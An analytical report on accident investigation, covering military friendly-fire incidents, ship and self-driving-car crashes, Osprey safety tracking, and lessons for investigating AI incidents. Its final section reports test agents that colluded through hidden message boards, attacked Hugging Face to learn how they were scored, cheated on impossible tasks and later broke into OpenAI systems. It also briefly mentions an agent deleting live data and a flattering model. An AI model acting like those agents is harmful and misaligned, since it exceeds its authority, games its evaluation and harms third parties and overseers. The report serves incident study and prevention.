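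The board could find faults on both sides because it had evidence from both. It had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, as well as statements from British and American witnesses. It also shared information openly with the US Army's parallel investigations. An RAF board had some reason to blame the Americans, so its criticism of the RAF's own aircraft and instructions makes the rest of its findings more credible.

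The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot missile destroyed on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account; Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot's seeker locked on to Lieutenant Nathan White's jet.

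The precaution adopted after the first accident therefore helped cause the second, because it gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. An AI company that restricts an agent after an incident could create a similar hazard if its staff don't understand how the restriction interacts with the agent's other settings.

The public waited more than 20 months for an official explanation, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. US Central Command stated in a summary released in December 2004 that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the summary did not explain the misidentification. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he did not stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was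 judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised that training for favouring rote drills over critical thinking.

A Pentagon advisory committee took a wider view. The Defense Science Board (2005) found three shortfalls:

- the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises;
- air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be very much alone;
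- the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The last point is partly about base rates. Patriot crews fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. They shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but nearly one in five of their engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The system would have looked excellent in a test that counted only errors per friendly flight.

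The Defense Science Board could see this because it had to assess the Patriot's performance in the whole war, including the successes. It heard from Raytheon (the manufacturer), the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators, Central Command and the National Security Agency, among others. It also admitted that there was often too little data to establish an incident's exact cause.

In a fourth inquiry, the general in charge of air-defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into Patriot crews' "lack of vigilance", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley, who led the work, looked beyond the crews and traced the problem back through the Patriot's history. The system's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. The Army at first told crews not to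 use that mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army grew confident in the mode, then cut operators' training and experience.

Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. His account deserves some caution because he is describing how he was proved right, but a warning written 11 years beforehand can't be hindsight. He also had long experience of the system, which a temporary board would struggle to match.

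### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble controlling the steering and speed at the same time, and ordered a sailor at the next station to take over the speed. In doing so, the crew also transferred the steering without realising it.

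The helmsman thought the steering had failed. The transfer had centred the rudder, so the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the second sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, because the touch-screen throttles were not linked. The other shaft ran at the old speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. The crew regained control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker.

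The U.S. Navy's first explanation was mostly about the crew. In *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), the Navy blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" and poor knowledge of the controls. The captain had also ignored advice to bring a larger, more specialised team to the bridge earlier.

Several of the sailors were on loan from a cruiser with different steering controls, and the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between stations. In its published account, the Navy treated these facts as training failures and did not ask why the controls were so easy to misunderstand. It kept two fuller investigations under legal privilege to protect the government in future lawsuits.

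The Navy completed a wider review on the same day, 23 October 2017. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, quotes the review's observation that designers tended to add automation without considering operators trained on older equipment. The Navy identified this different kind of cause because its leaders had asked a broader question, and it did not need an independent investigator to do so.

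The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The bridge team's mistakes and the captain's use of a backup steering mode were only contributing factors. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB releases its analysis of the USS John S McCain collision* explains that this mode removed a safeguard that normally required two people to complete a transfer of steering.

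According to PassageMaker's reprint of the findings, the NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control. The NTSB could compare the Navy with merchant shipping, which had rest standards that the destroyer lacked.

The Navy later surveyed its crews, who strongly preferred physical throttles, and announced that it would start installing them in 2020, as the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers in wake of USS McCain* reported. Physical throttles directly address one of the errors, because a sailor can see or feel whether both are moving together. They do much less to prevent an accidental transfer of steering. To prevent that, the NTSB recommended using computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, according to Naval Technology's *US Navy to replace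 touchscreens with mechanical controls*.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Within a day or so, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether the car or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

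The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and published a very different account in November 2019. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
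| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other object | Partly in the path, so it planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the path; it began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore never detected that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

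The car had time to stop when it was about 50 metres from Herzberg, the point at which its software first classified her as a bicycle. At 44 miles an hour (19.7 metres per second), firm braking of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres (*v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is braking).

Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, it would rely on the operator instead of braking as hard as possible. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

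Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to catch whatever the software missed but had been streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn and rarely checked its in-car video. It had no dedicated safety manager for the programme. The NTSB attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona's transport department for not overseeing the tests closely enough.

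The NTSB could identify these causes because Uber's engineers helped it interpret the logs and because it could examine the state as well as the company. Even so, it gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. In the McCain case it did roughly the reverse. Which cause comes first matters outside the inquiry because many people will read only the probable cause. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

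### Driverless cars since Tempe

Later self-driving cars have no operator who could be blamed for a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car drove about six metres to pull over, dragging her underneath.

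Cruise's first public account emphasised the human driver and left out the dragging. California suspended its permits. The company then commissioned engineers to examine the software and a law firm to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. The lawyers found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, which a purely technical inquiry would have missed. Their findings show that investigators paid by a company can sometimes be severe on it, although by then Cruise had already lost its permits and its chief executive had resigned.

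The NTSB has also begun to investigate before anyone gets hurt. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo had issued a software recall the month before, and the school district reported that violations had continued after an earlier update. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff, so investigators need records of those exchanges as well as the driving logs.

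### Automated military aircraft and boats

Britain has published some of the most useful reports on highly automated military aircraft. The Army's Watchkeeper drone lands itself while its crew gives instructions through a computer. In June 2018, one touched down at an airfield in Wales, but its software did not register the landing in time and began to climb away. The crew saw the drone running onto the grass and cut the engine, and it came down in trees. The crew's decision to cut the engine was the immediate cause of the crash, but the service inquiry also explained the software error that had confused them.

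Another Watchkeeper had crashed at the same airfield in 2014 after the crew overrode some of its protections. The software wrongly registered that the drone had landed and pushed its nose down. The F-35A that crashed in Alaska in 2025 also went into ground mode while it was in the air. The mechanisms differed, but in all three crashes the aircraft's systems incorrectly registered whether it was on the ground. A board investigating one crash is unlikely to notice such a pattern unless someone compares reports across manufacturers and countries.

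The public knows less about accidents involving autonomous boats. In August 2025 Reuters reported that two of the US Navy's drone boats had collided during a test off California, and that another had capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Reuters' sources described a mixture of software failures and human error, but an account without logs can't be much more specific.

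### Ding's explanation

Ding argues that accidents like these often begin years earlier, when an armed force buys and develops its software. The US military has usually followed a *waterfall* process, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software. Users have little say until testing, when major changes are slow and expensive.

Ding describes three results: operators get confusing displays and controls, developers fail to foresee how people will use the system, and known faults stay in place because it is too late to redesign the software. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost timing precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because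 they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

Two older theories compete with Ding's. According to *normal accident* theory, complex, tightly connected systems inevitably fail in unexpected ways. Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* argue that well-trained, cautious teams can operate such systems safely. Ding accepts much of both theories but thinks they focus too much on what happens after a system enters service.

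His most striking evidence concerns the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. The official 153-page investigation report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

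Jaffe's managers reasonably objected that screen space was limited, extra information might overload the crew, and the radar could make the calculation unreliable. The crew may also have been misled by a change in tracking numbers. On one reconstruction, the ship's computer gave the airliner's number to a different aircraft, which really was descending. Ding replies that the software should have alerted the crew to the change.

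Ding also suggests that inquiries miss such causes because military boards usually consist of operators who don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. This is plausible, but Ding bases it on an interview with one expert. The Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory both examined the Patriot's design, so the problem probably depends on the type of inquiry.

### Where the explanation fits and where it doesn't

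| Case | Evidence for Ding's explanation | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Overly broad missile criteria | The jet's faulty identification system, missing radios and poor routing |
| F/A-18 | An automatic mode with few points at which operators could intervene | Radar interference, an improvised standby rule and an ambiguous order |
| McCain | Touch-screen controls designed without the Navy's own human-factors experts | Borrowed sailors, fatigue and the captain's choices |
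| Uber | Dangerous design choices made before the crash | Uber wrote the software itself and updated it often |

The McCain collision supports Ding's argument best. Sailors told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, so the hazard was known before the collision. However, the waterfall process can't explain why this destroyer collided and others with the same controls did not. It may have raised the risk for all of them, with tiredness and poor preparation determining which one had the accident.

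The Tornado shootdown is a weaker case. The RAF board concluded that a working encrypted reply from the jet would have prevented it, even with the Patriot's flaws. Ding attributes the failed identification technology to Raytheon, but the Defense Science Board treated it as a problem that went beyond the Patriot. Ding also concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee the radar interference that produced the false track in the F/A-18 shootdown.

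Some of the decisive choices came after the Patriot entered service, when the Army chose to rely on automatic mode and to shorten operators' training, against its own earlier guidance. More feedback during development might have produced a better automatic mode, but it could not have stopped the Army from using that mode unwisely.

Failures of command were also involved when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 in December 2024. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a warning to stop shooting came over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that officials considered the accident preventable despite the pressure of combat. A better display might have prevented the first mistake,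 but an officer would still have had to order the cease-fire.

Ding recommends involving users early and revising software often. He cites the Air Force's planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers used feedback from the operations centre to fix an outage within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that one successful mission is limited evidence, and he offers no comparable sample of waterfall projects that worked safely.

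The Uber case is a bigger problem for the remedy, because the company could change its software quickly and had its own operators testing it every day, but still built a car that could not handle a pedestrian crossing mid-block. AI developers also revise their products often and collect plenty of feedback. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it seemed to like it. Feedback helps only if it comes from people who can recognise the danger and someone with authority acts on it.

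Ding's broader point still holds despite these objections. An AI investigation should examine the period before deployment and interview people who have since left the company. To show that development contributed to the accident, investigators should look for a warning dated before the accident, a test that had already exposed the fault, or a postponed fix. Without such evidence, a design choice that looks bad after the accident may have been reasonable when it was made.

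## Turning findings into changed practice

Corrected software for a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia arrived on 26 February 1991, the day after an Iraqi missile killed 28 soldiers. To avoid delays like this, the US Air Force gives every safety recommendation an owner and keeps it open until a safety official agrees to close it.

### How a recommendation gets an owner

The Department of the Air Force tells safety boards to consider remedies in a fixed order of preference: a design change, then a safety device, then a warning device, and lastly training or procedures. If a mechanic fits a valve backwards, the board should first consider a valve that fits only one way. Adding a paragraph to the manual is cheaper, but it works only if every mechanic remembers it, even on a night shift.

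Boards must not recommend that commanders brief people about the accident or remind them to do their jobs properly. They should also avoid asking only for a study, because an office could finish the study and change nothing. Each recommendation contains one action with a definite end point. It should normally describe the problem and let engineers choose the solution, so a board would ask for a "more sensitive" fire sensor rather than an infrared one. A board that makes no recommendations after an on-duty Class A or B mishap has to explain why.

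One office leads on each recommendation, although others can help. The lead office usually belongs to the command that bears most of the risk or controls the money. The board must contact that office before publishing and record the name and phone number of the person who will handle the work. Many of the people doing the work can't read the privileged report, so the board also writes one non-privileged sentence describing the hazard.

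A board can't assign a recommendation to an organisation outside the department. If the remedy depends on the FAA, for example, the board assigns the recommendation to the Air Force office that deals with the FAA, and that office has to persuade the agency to act.

### Who can accept, change or close it

The report's release opens a 45-day comment period for the convening authority, the affected commanders, the offices assigned follow-up work and anyone whose actions the board called a cause. The Safety Center treats silence as agreement. The chief of safety then issues a *memorandum of final evaluation*, which sets the Air Force's official position on the causes and recommendations. It can differ from the board's view, but the board's report stays on file with it. If the memorandum names someone as a cause whom the board did not, that person can respond before the memorandum is released.

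The lead office must then report progress every six months, including delays and the percentage of aircraft modified. Most major commands also hold a hazard review board at least twice a year, where the commander or deputy sees every open recommendation from a serious mishap and why any have stayed open for more than two years.

An office can ask to close a recommendation after carrying it out, choosing a different remedy or deciding to take no action. It can also ask if the equipment has left service or the recommendation duplicates another. If the office chose a different remedy or none, a senior commander must first accept the remaining risk. For a Class A or B mishap, that commander is normally the head or deputy head of a major command. The Safety Center's vice commander makes the final decision on closing recommendations from on-duty Class A and B mishaps.

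The department gives the example of a general who accepts updated emergency procedures instead of new software. This replaces a fix at the top of the order of preference with one at the bottom, but at least a named general is responsible for the choice.

The evidence required to close a recommendation is weaker. An office must upload the new manual pages or records showing that every aircraft has the new part. This proves that somebody did the work, but not that it reduced the hazard. The rules also set no final deadline, so a recommendation can stay open for years as long as the office keeps filing updates.

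### Routes into daily work

Many fixes reach mechanics and crews through *technical orders*, the Air Force's binding instructions for maintaining and operating equipment. One type requires a modification or inspection across a whole fleet by a set date. Training can change more quickly, but it depends on people remembering it under pressure. Changes in tactics affect how crews fly a mission, such as how far apart they stay in formation. Doctrine, the general principles that units plan by, usually changes last because it affects many units and often more than one service.

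Grounding aircraft is the fastest way to turn a finding into changed practice. Losey (2023) reported in *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch-related part fixed* that all three services that fly the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, would ground some of them until mechanics replaced a part connected to the engine.

A restriction can also apply to only part of a fleet. In November 2024, a flawed gear failed on an Osprey, but the crew landed safely. Investigators reviewed the fleet's history and found that most failures of this kind happened early in a gear's life. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, aircraft with newer gears then had to fly under additional restrictions. Without that research, someone might reasonably have restricted the aircraft with the oldest gears instead.

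### The Osprey's known faults

Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. A joint office under Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy's aircraft-engineering organisation, manages the Osprey for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy.

One fault is *hard clutch engagement*, in which a clutch slips and then suddenly grips again, sending a surge of power through the aircraft's drive system. After first seeing it in 2010, the programme redesigned the clutch and updated crews' procedures and simulators, but it did not fully understand how the assembly around the clutch failed. On 8 June 2022, the fault killed five Marines in California. Defense One's *Gearbox problem caused fatal Osprey crash, Marines say* (2023) counted this as the 16th such event and the first to kill anyone. The programme had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023, when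 it limited how long the assembly could stay in use.

The other fault is in the gears that turn the rotors. On 29 November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Yakushima, Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The public report attributed the crash to a catastrophic failure of the left gearbox. Engineering reports suggested that a gear had cracked at an *inclusion*, an impurity that leaves a weak point in the steel. The Air Force's legal board also faulted the pilot for continuing to fly after repeated warnings of metal chips in the gearbox.

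The Air Current reported that NAVAIR had known about the risk from inclusions for more than ten years without telling the people who flew the aircraft. Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in GAO's testimony, *Osprey Aircraft*, that this had limited the services' opportunities to change their guidance and training. A crew that knew a chip warning might mean a gear was about to break would have had a much stronger reason to land. New gears take years to make and fit, but the programme could have warned crews about the old ones within days.

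### The two reviews of December 2025

GAO and NAVAIR published separate reviews of the Osprey on 12 December 2025. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) describes NAVAIR's findings on 12 recent Class A mishaps. Seven involved failed parts, and in five, a risk already in NAVAIR's database had led to a catastrophe.

The Osprey had 28 unresolved risks that could destroy an aircraft or kill someone. According to Newsday, they had been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six years for the Navy's other aircraft. NAVAIR expected 12 of them to occur at least once per million flight hours. Six of those 12 had already caused 74 events in flight, including three catastrophic ones. NAVAIR concluded that "risks were often identified but not actively worked to closure".

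GAO counted 79 formal risk assessments since 2010. The programme had closed 45 by June 2025 and was still monitoring 15, including six general hazards such as bird strikes. It had not yet analysed or dealt with the other 19.

Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) gives NAVAIR's target dates for the lasting repairs as 2033 for the gearboxes and 2034 for the assembly involved in the clutch fault. The new gears use steel melted three times instead of twice, to remove more impurities. The programme estimated that this would cut inclusion failures by 85 per cent, but that catastrophic failures would still occur more than once per million flight hours. If catastrophic failures also fall by 85 per cent, the old gears must fail catastrophically more than 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, times per million hours. Crews will fly with some of the old gears for years, so the vibration sensors that the programme is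 now installing matter a lot.

Squadrons told the programme that heavy workloads, inexperienced mechanics and rushed pilot training were among their main safety concerns. The joint office treated these as out of scope because the services control staffing and training, so nobody analysed the risks or decided what to do about them.

The services also shared too little information with one another. They held no joint conference on flying the Osprey between 2020 and 2025, and did not routinely send hazard and accident reports to each other's units.

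An Air Force safety board could not easily have solved this, because the department's rules would have required it to assign a gear replacement to an Air Force office, which would then have had to persuade a programme run by the Navy. The Navy had a more basic problem. Reviews of the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017 included no way to track their recommendations, which had little effect. In 2025 NAVAIR was still recommending that somebody define how to close recommendations from mishaps.

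NAVAIR (2025) says the Osprey is airworthy under its current controls and that the services are carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO's page for *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) still listed all five as open in July 2026.

### How dangerous the Osprey is

GAO compared Class A and B accidents in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years with the average for the previous eight.

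| Osprey operator | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

The counts are small. There were 18 accidents in the two later years, and at the earlier rates the same amount of flying would have produced about 11. If accidents are independent and the true rate had not changed, the chance of seeing 18 or more would be roughly 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test overstates the evidence for a real increase. A House committee asked for the review after a run of fatal crashes, and a period chosen for that reason will tend to have a high count even if the underlying rate is unchanged.

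SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) disputes GAO's account of the Osprey's safety. It puts the Marine Osprey's Class A accident rate for 2015 to 2024 at about 2.56 per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67. Both sets of figures can be right, because SLDinfo leaves out Class B accidents and the Air Force's Ospreys. GAO ranked the Marine version among the ten worst of 21 aircraft types in nine years out of ten, but that mostly means only that it was in the worse half. The Air Force version's record is much harder to dismiss, because it had the highest rate of 37 types in five of nine years.

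Expensive parts explain some of the difference. Programme staff told GAO that damage to these parts pushes Osprey accidents into higher classes (Breaking Defense, 2025). But the accidents that caused the 20 deaths would be Class A whatever the parts cost.

### Whether investigations lower accident rates

Over the long run, US military flying has become far safer. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996. The Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1947, and since the 1980s the rate has mostly been below two.

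The recent trend is worse. The rate of Class A aviation accidents was 55 per cent higher in the 2024 fiscal year than in 2020, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren released in late 2025. This compares only two years, so one unusual year could change the result considerably.

Congress had already set up a National Commission on Military Aviation Safety because it was worried about rising losses. The commission reported in December 2020 that accidents since 2013 had killed 224 people, destroyed 186 aircraft and cost $11.6 billion. It found several contributing causes: pilots were flying too little, experienced mechanics and spare parts were scarce, budgets were unpredictable, and units were working at a relentless pace. It recommended a joint safety council to collect consistent data and spot trends across the services, and Congress created one in 2021.

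A safety board looking into one crash can't resolve most of these problems. It can find that a pilot had flown too few hours, but the officer who receives that finding can't make Congress pass a budget on time.

It is difficult to say how much of the long improvement came from investigations. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and the Navy introduced angled carrier decks and standard flight manuals. Some of those changes were responses to accidents, so they can't all be treated as rival explanations. The mix of aircraft and missions also changed, as did the cost thresholds for each accident class. The recent rise doesn't prove that investigations have stopped working, since the rate might have been higher without them.

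Tracking one fault is more informative than tracking the overall accident rate. There were 16 hard clutch engagements in about twelve and a half years, or 1.3 a year. NAVAIR's review implies that they stopped once the programme limited the assembly's life in 2023. If the limit had done nothing, the chance of going *t* years without an event would be e^(−1.3*t*), or about 7 per cent after two years and 2 per cent after three. This is fairly good evidence that the limit worked, although groundings also reduced the flying. A service could get stronger evidence by fitting a new part to some aircraft first and comparing them with the rest.

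### Public pressure after the Washington collision

The NTSB publishes its recommendations, and the Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to any addressed to the department, which includes the FAA. The NTSB then rates each response acceptable or unacceptable, and can keep a recommendation open until the recipient acts.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the January 2025 collision near Washington between an Army helicopter and a regional jet. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported that by September 2026 the board had rated 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable. The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft and can warn a crew about them. The NTSB wants aircraft to carry it in all airspace where they must already broadcast their own position. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said simulations showed that the equipment could have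 warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

The FAA had not said whether it would propose such a rule. It had ordered more separation between helicopters and aeroplanes, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more. The NTSB is rating responses to its own advice and doesn't have to weigh the cost of equipping thousands of aircraft, so a poor rating does not prove the FAA wrong. A simulated warning also can't show how the crews would have responded to it. But anyone can see which recommendation is in dispute and ask the FAA for its reasons.

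That is a major advantage over the Air Force's tracking system, which is closed to the public. But the Air Force requires a named commander to formally accept the risk of doing nothing, which is also an advantage. An AI scheme could do both by publishing each refusal to act with the name of the executive who approved it.

### What an AI recommendation would need

The Air Force's order of preference would be a good starting point for repairs to AI systems.

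| Order of preference | Aircraft | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | A valve that fits only one way round | Test credentials that can't reach live data |
| Safety device | A lock that stops the landing gear retracting on the ground | Software that blocks mass deletions |
| Warning device | A cockpit alarm | An alert to staff when an agent starts deleting files |
| Training or procedure | A new checklist step | A new line in the system prompt |

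Retraining the model is hard to place in this order. It changes the product itself, as a new part would, but the model may still fail in a slightly different situation, as a retrained person might. Investigators should probably treat retraining as a weak remedy until tests show otherwise.

Each recommendation should go to a named person at one organisation. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, separate recommendations could go to Railway about its backups, to PocketOS about its credentials and to Anthropic about the model. No one would be responsible for acting on a recommendation to "the AI industry". A deployer's internal inquiry would have the same problem as an Air Force board, because it can't give the developer orders, so contracts should require suppliers to respond to its recommendations.

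It makes sense to set two deadlines, one for temporary protection and one for the permanent repair. A developer can usually warn its customers or switch off a tool within days, even if retraining the model takes months. If the developer misses the second deadline, the matter should go to the board of directors or a regulator.

The developer should publicly accept the recommendation, propose an alternative or refuse with reasons, and ninety days seems a reasonable time limit. A temporary measure shouldn't have to wait for that response. The investigator should then rate the response, since companies will rarely call their own answers unacceptable. Details that would help an attacker can stay confidential until the repair is ready.

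AI developers can test a repair much faster than the Osprey programme, which needed years of flying to learn whether its clutch limit worked. A developer can rerun a failed task thousands of times in a day. But a model trained on the original incident may learn to pass only that test, so investigators should keep some variations of it secret. They should also check that the agent still completes ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses every task would also pass. Unlike the Air Force, they should close a recommendation only when the failure rate has fallen, and then keep monitoring the system in real use.

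Somebody who isn't responsible for sales should be able to suspend a model or one of its functions. A developer can do this almost instantly for a model on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Suspension can also cause harm, for example if hospital staff lose a triage tool without warning and are out of practice at working without it. Narrow restrictions, like those placed on Ospreys with newer gears, are often better, provided investigators know enough about the fault to choose the right ones.

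**Sharing across rival companies.** Three armed services flying the same aircraft for the same government did not routinely share warnings, so rival companies are unlikely to do so through goodwill alone. An independent body should share the warnings for them. It could describe each hazard in one sentence, as the Air Force does, for example "An agent with test credentials can delete live data and its backups." That sentence contains no testimony or trade secrets, but another developer could check its own products against it the same day.

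The independent body should send urgent warnings privately first if publishing them would help attackers. It should also require every recipient to report whether its systems have the same weakness and how it has responded. NAVAIR's engineers had written down the danger from inclusions years before the Yakushima crash, but nobody had to make sure the crews knew.

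## How outsiders investigated the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. The incident fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, though the state later sued OpenAI over it.

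OpenAI ran its own inquiry and also let three outsiders investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and explains at unusual length why some of its own evidence may be wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

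The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening, expecting to stay two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts. On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they learned that OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way contains little about agents that refrained from attacking.

The investigators noted such gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August. It supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some duplicated the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 distinct transcripts in total. OpenAI also provided a copy of the board, in which the investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

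On their third visit, the investigators learned that a term on the board, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was an agent's name. It usually meant an agent that had organised much of the cheating. If they had stopped after two visits, they might have published without recognising one of the main coordinators.

The outside investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, which is faster than the Air Force's nominal timetable for a safety board.

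Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had reported in July that they did it to steal solutions to the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be hacked in the way the task requires, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hiding the answers better would therefore have done little to prevent the attack.

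The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the board at the time joined in. Their original instructions had limited them to one specified weakness in the target, so a more strongly worded prompt seems a poor remedy.

### The questions that OpenAI left out

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for inquiries of this kind. The Decoder's account divides the proposal's questions into those about the misbehaviour and those about its root causes. The table compares these questions with what OpenAI agreed to.

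| Question for a full inquiry | August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions? | Included |
| What safeguards were active? | Their effectiveness was out of scope |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Included |
| Did they take steps to deceive people? | Included, as a question about concealment |
| Did separate copies of a model work together? | Included |
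| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Left out |
| Was the incident part of a broader pattern? | Left out |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it emerge suddenly? | Left out |
| Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the root causes? | Left out |

The August inquiry had seven questions, four of which the table marks as included. The other three were what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The impossible tasks made it a sensible question, but it also directed attention to the test and away from how OpenAI had trained the agents.

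OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. So were the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outside investigators also could not examine an episode on 19 July, when a more capable model hacked OpenAI's internal systems. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incident, considers that episode much more serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

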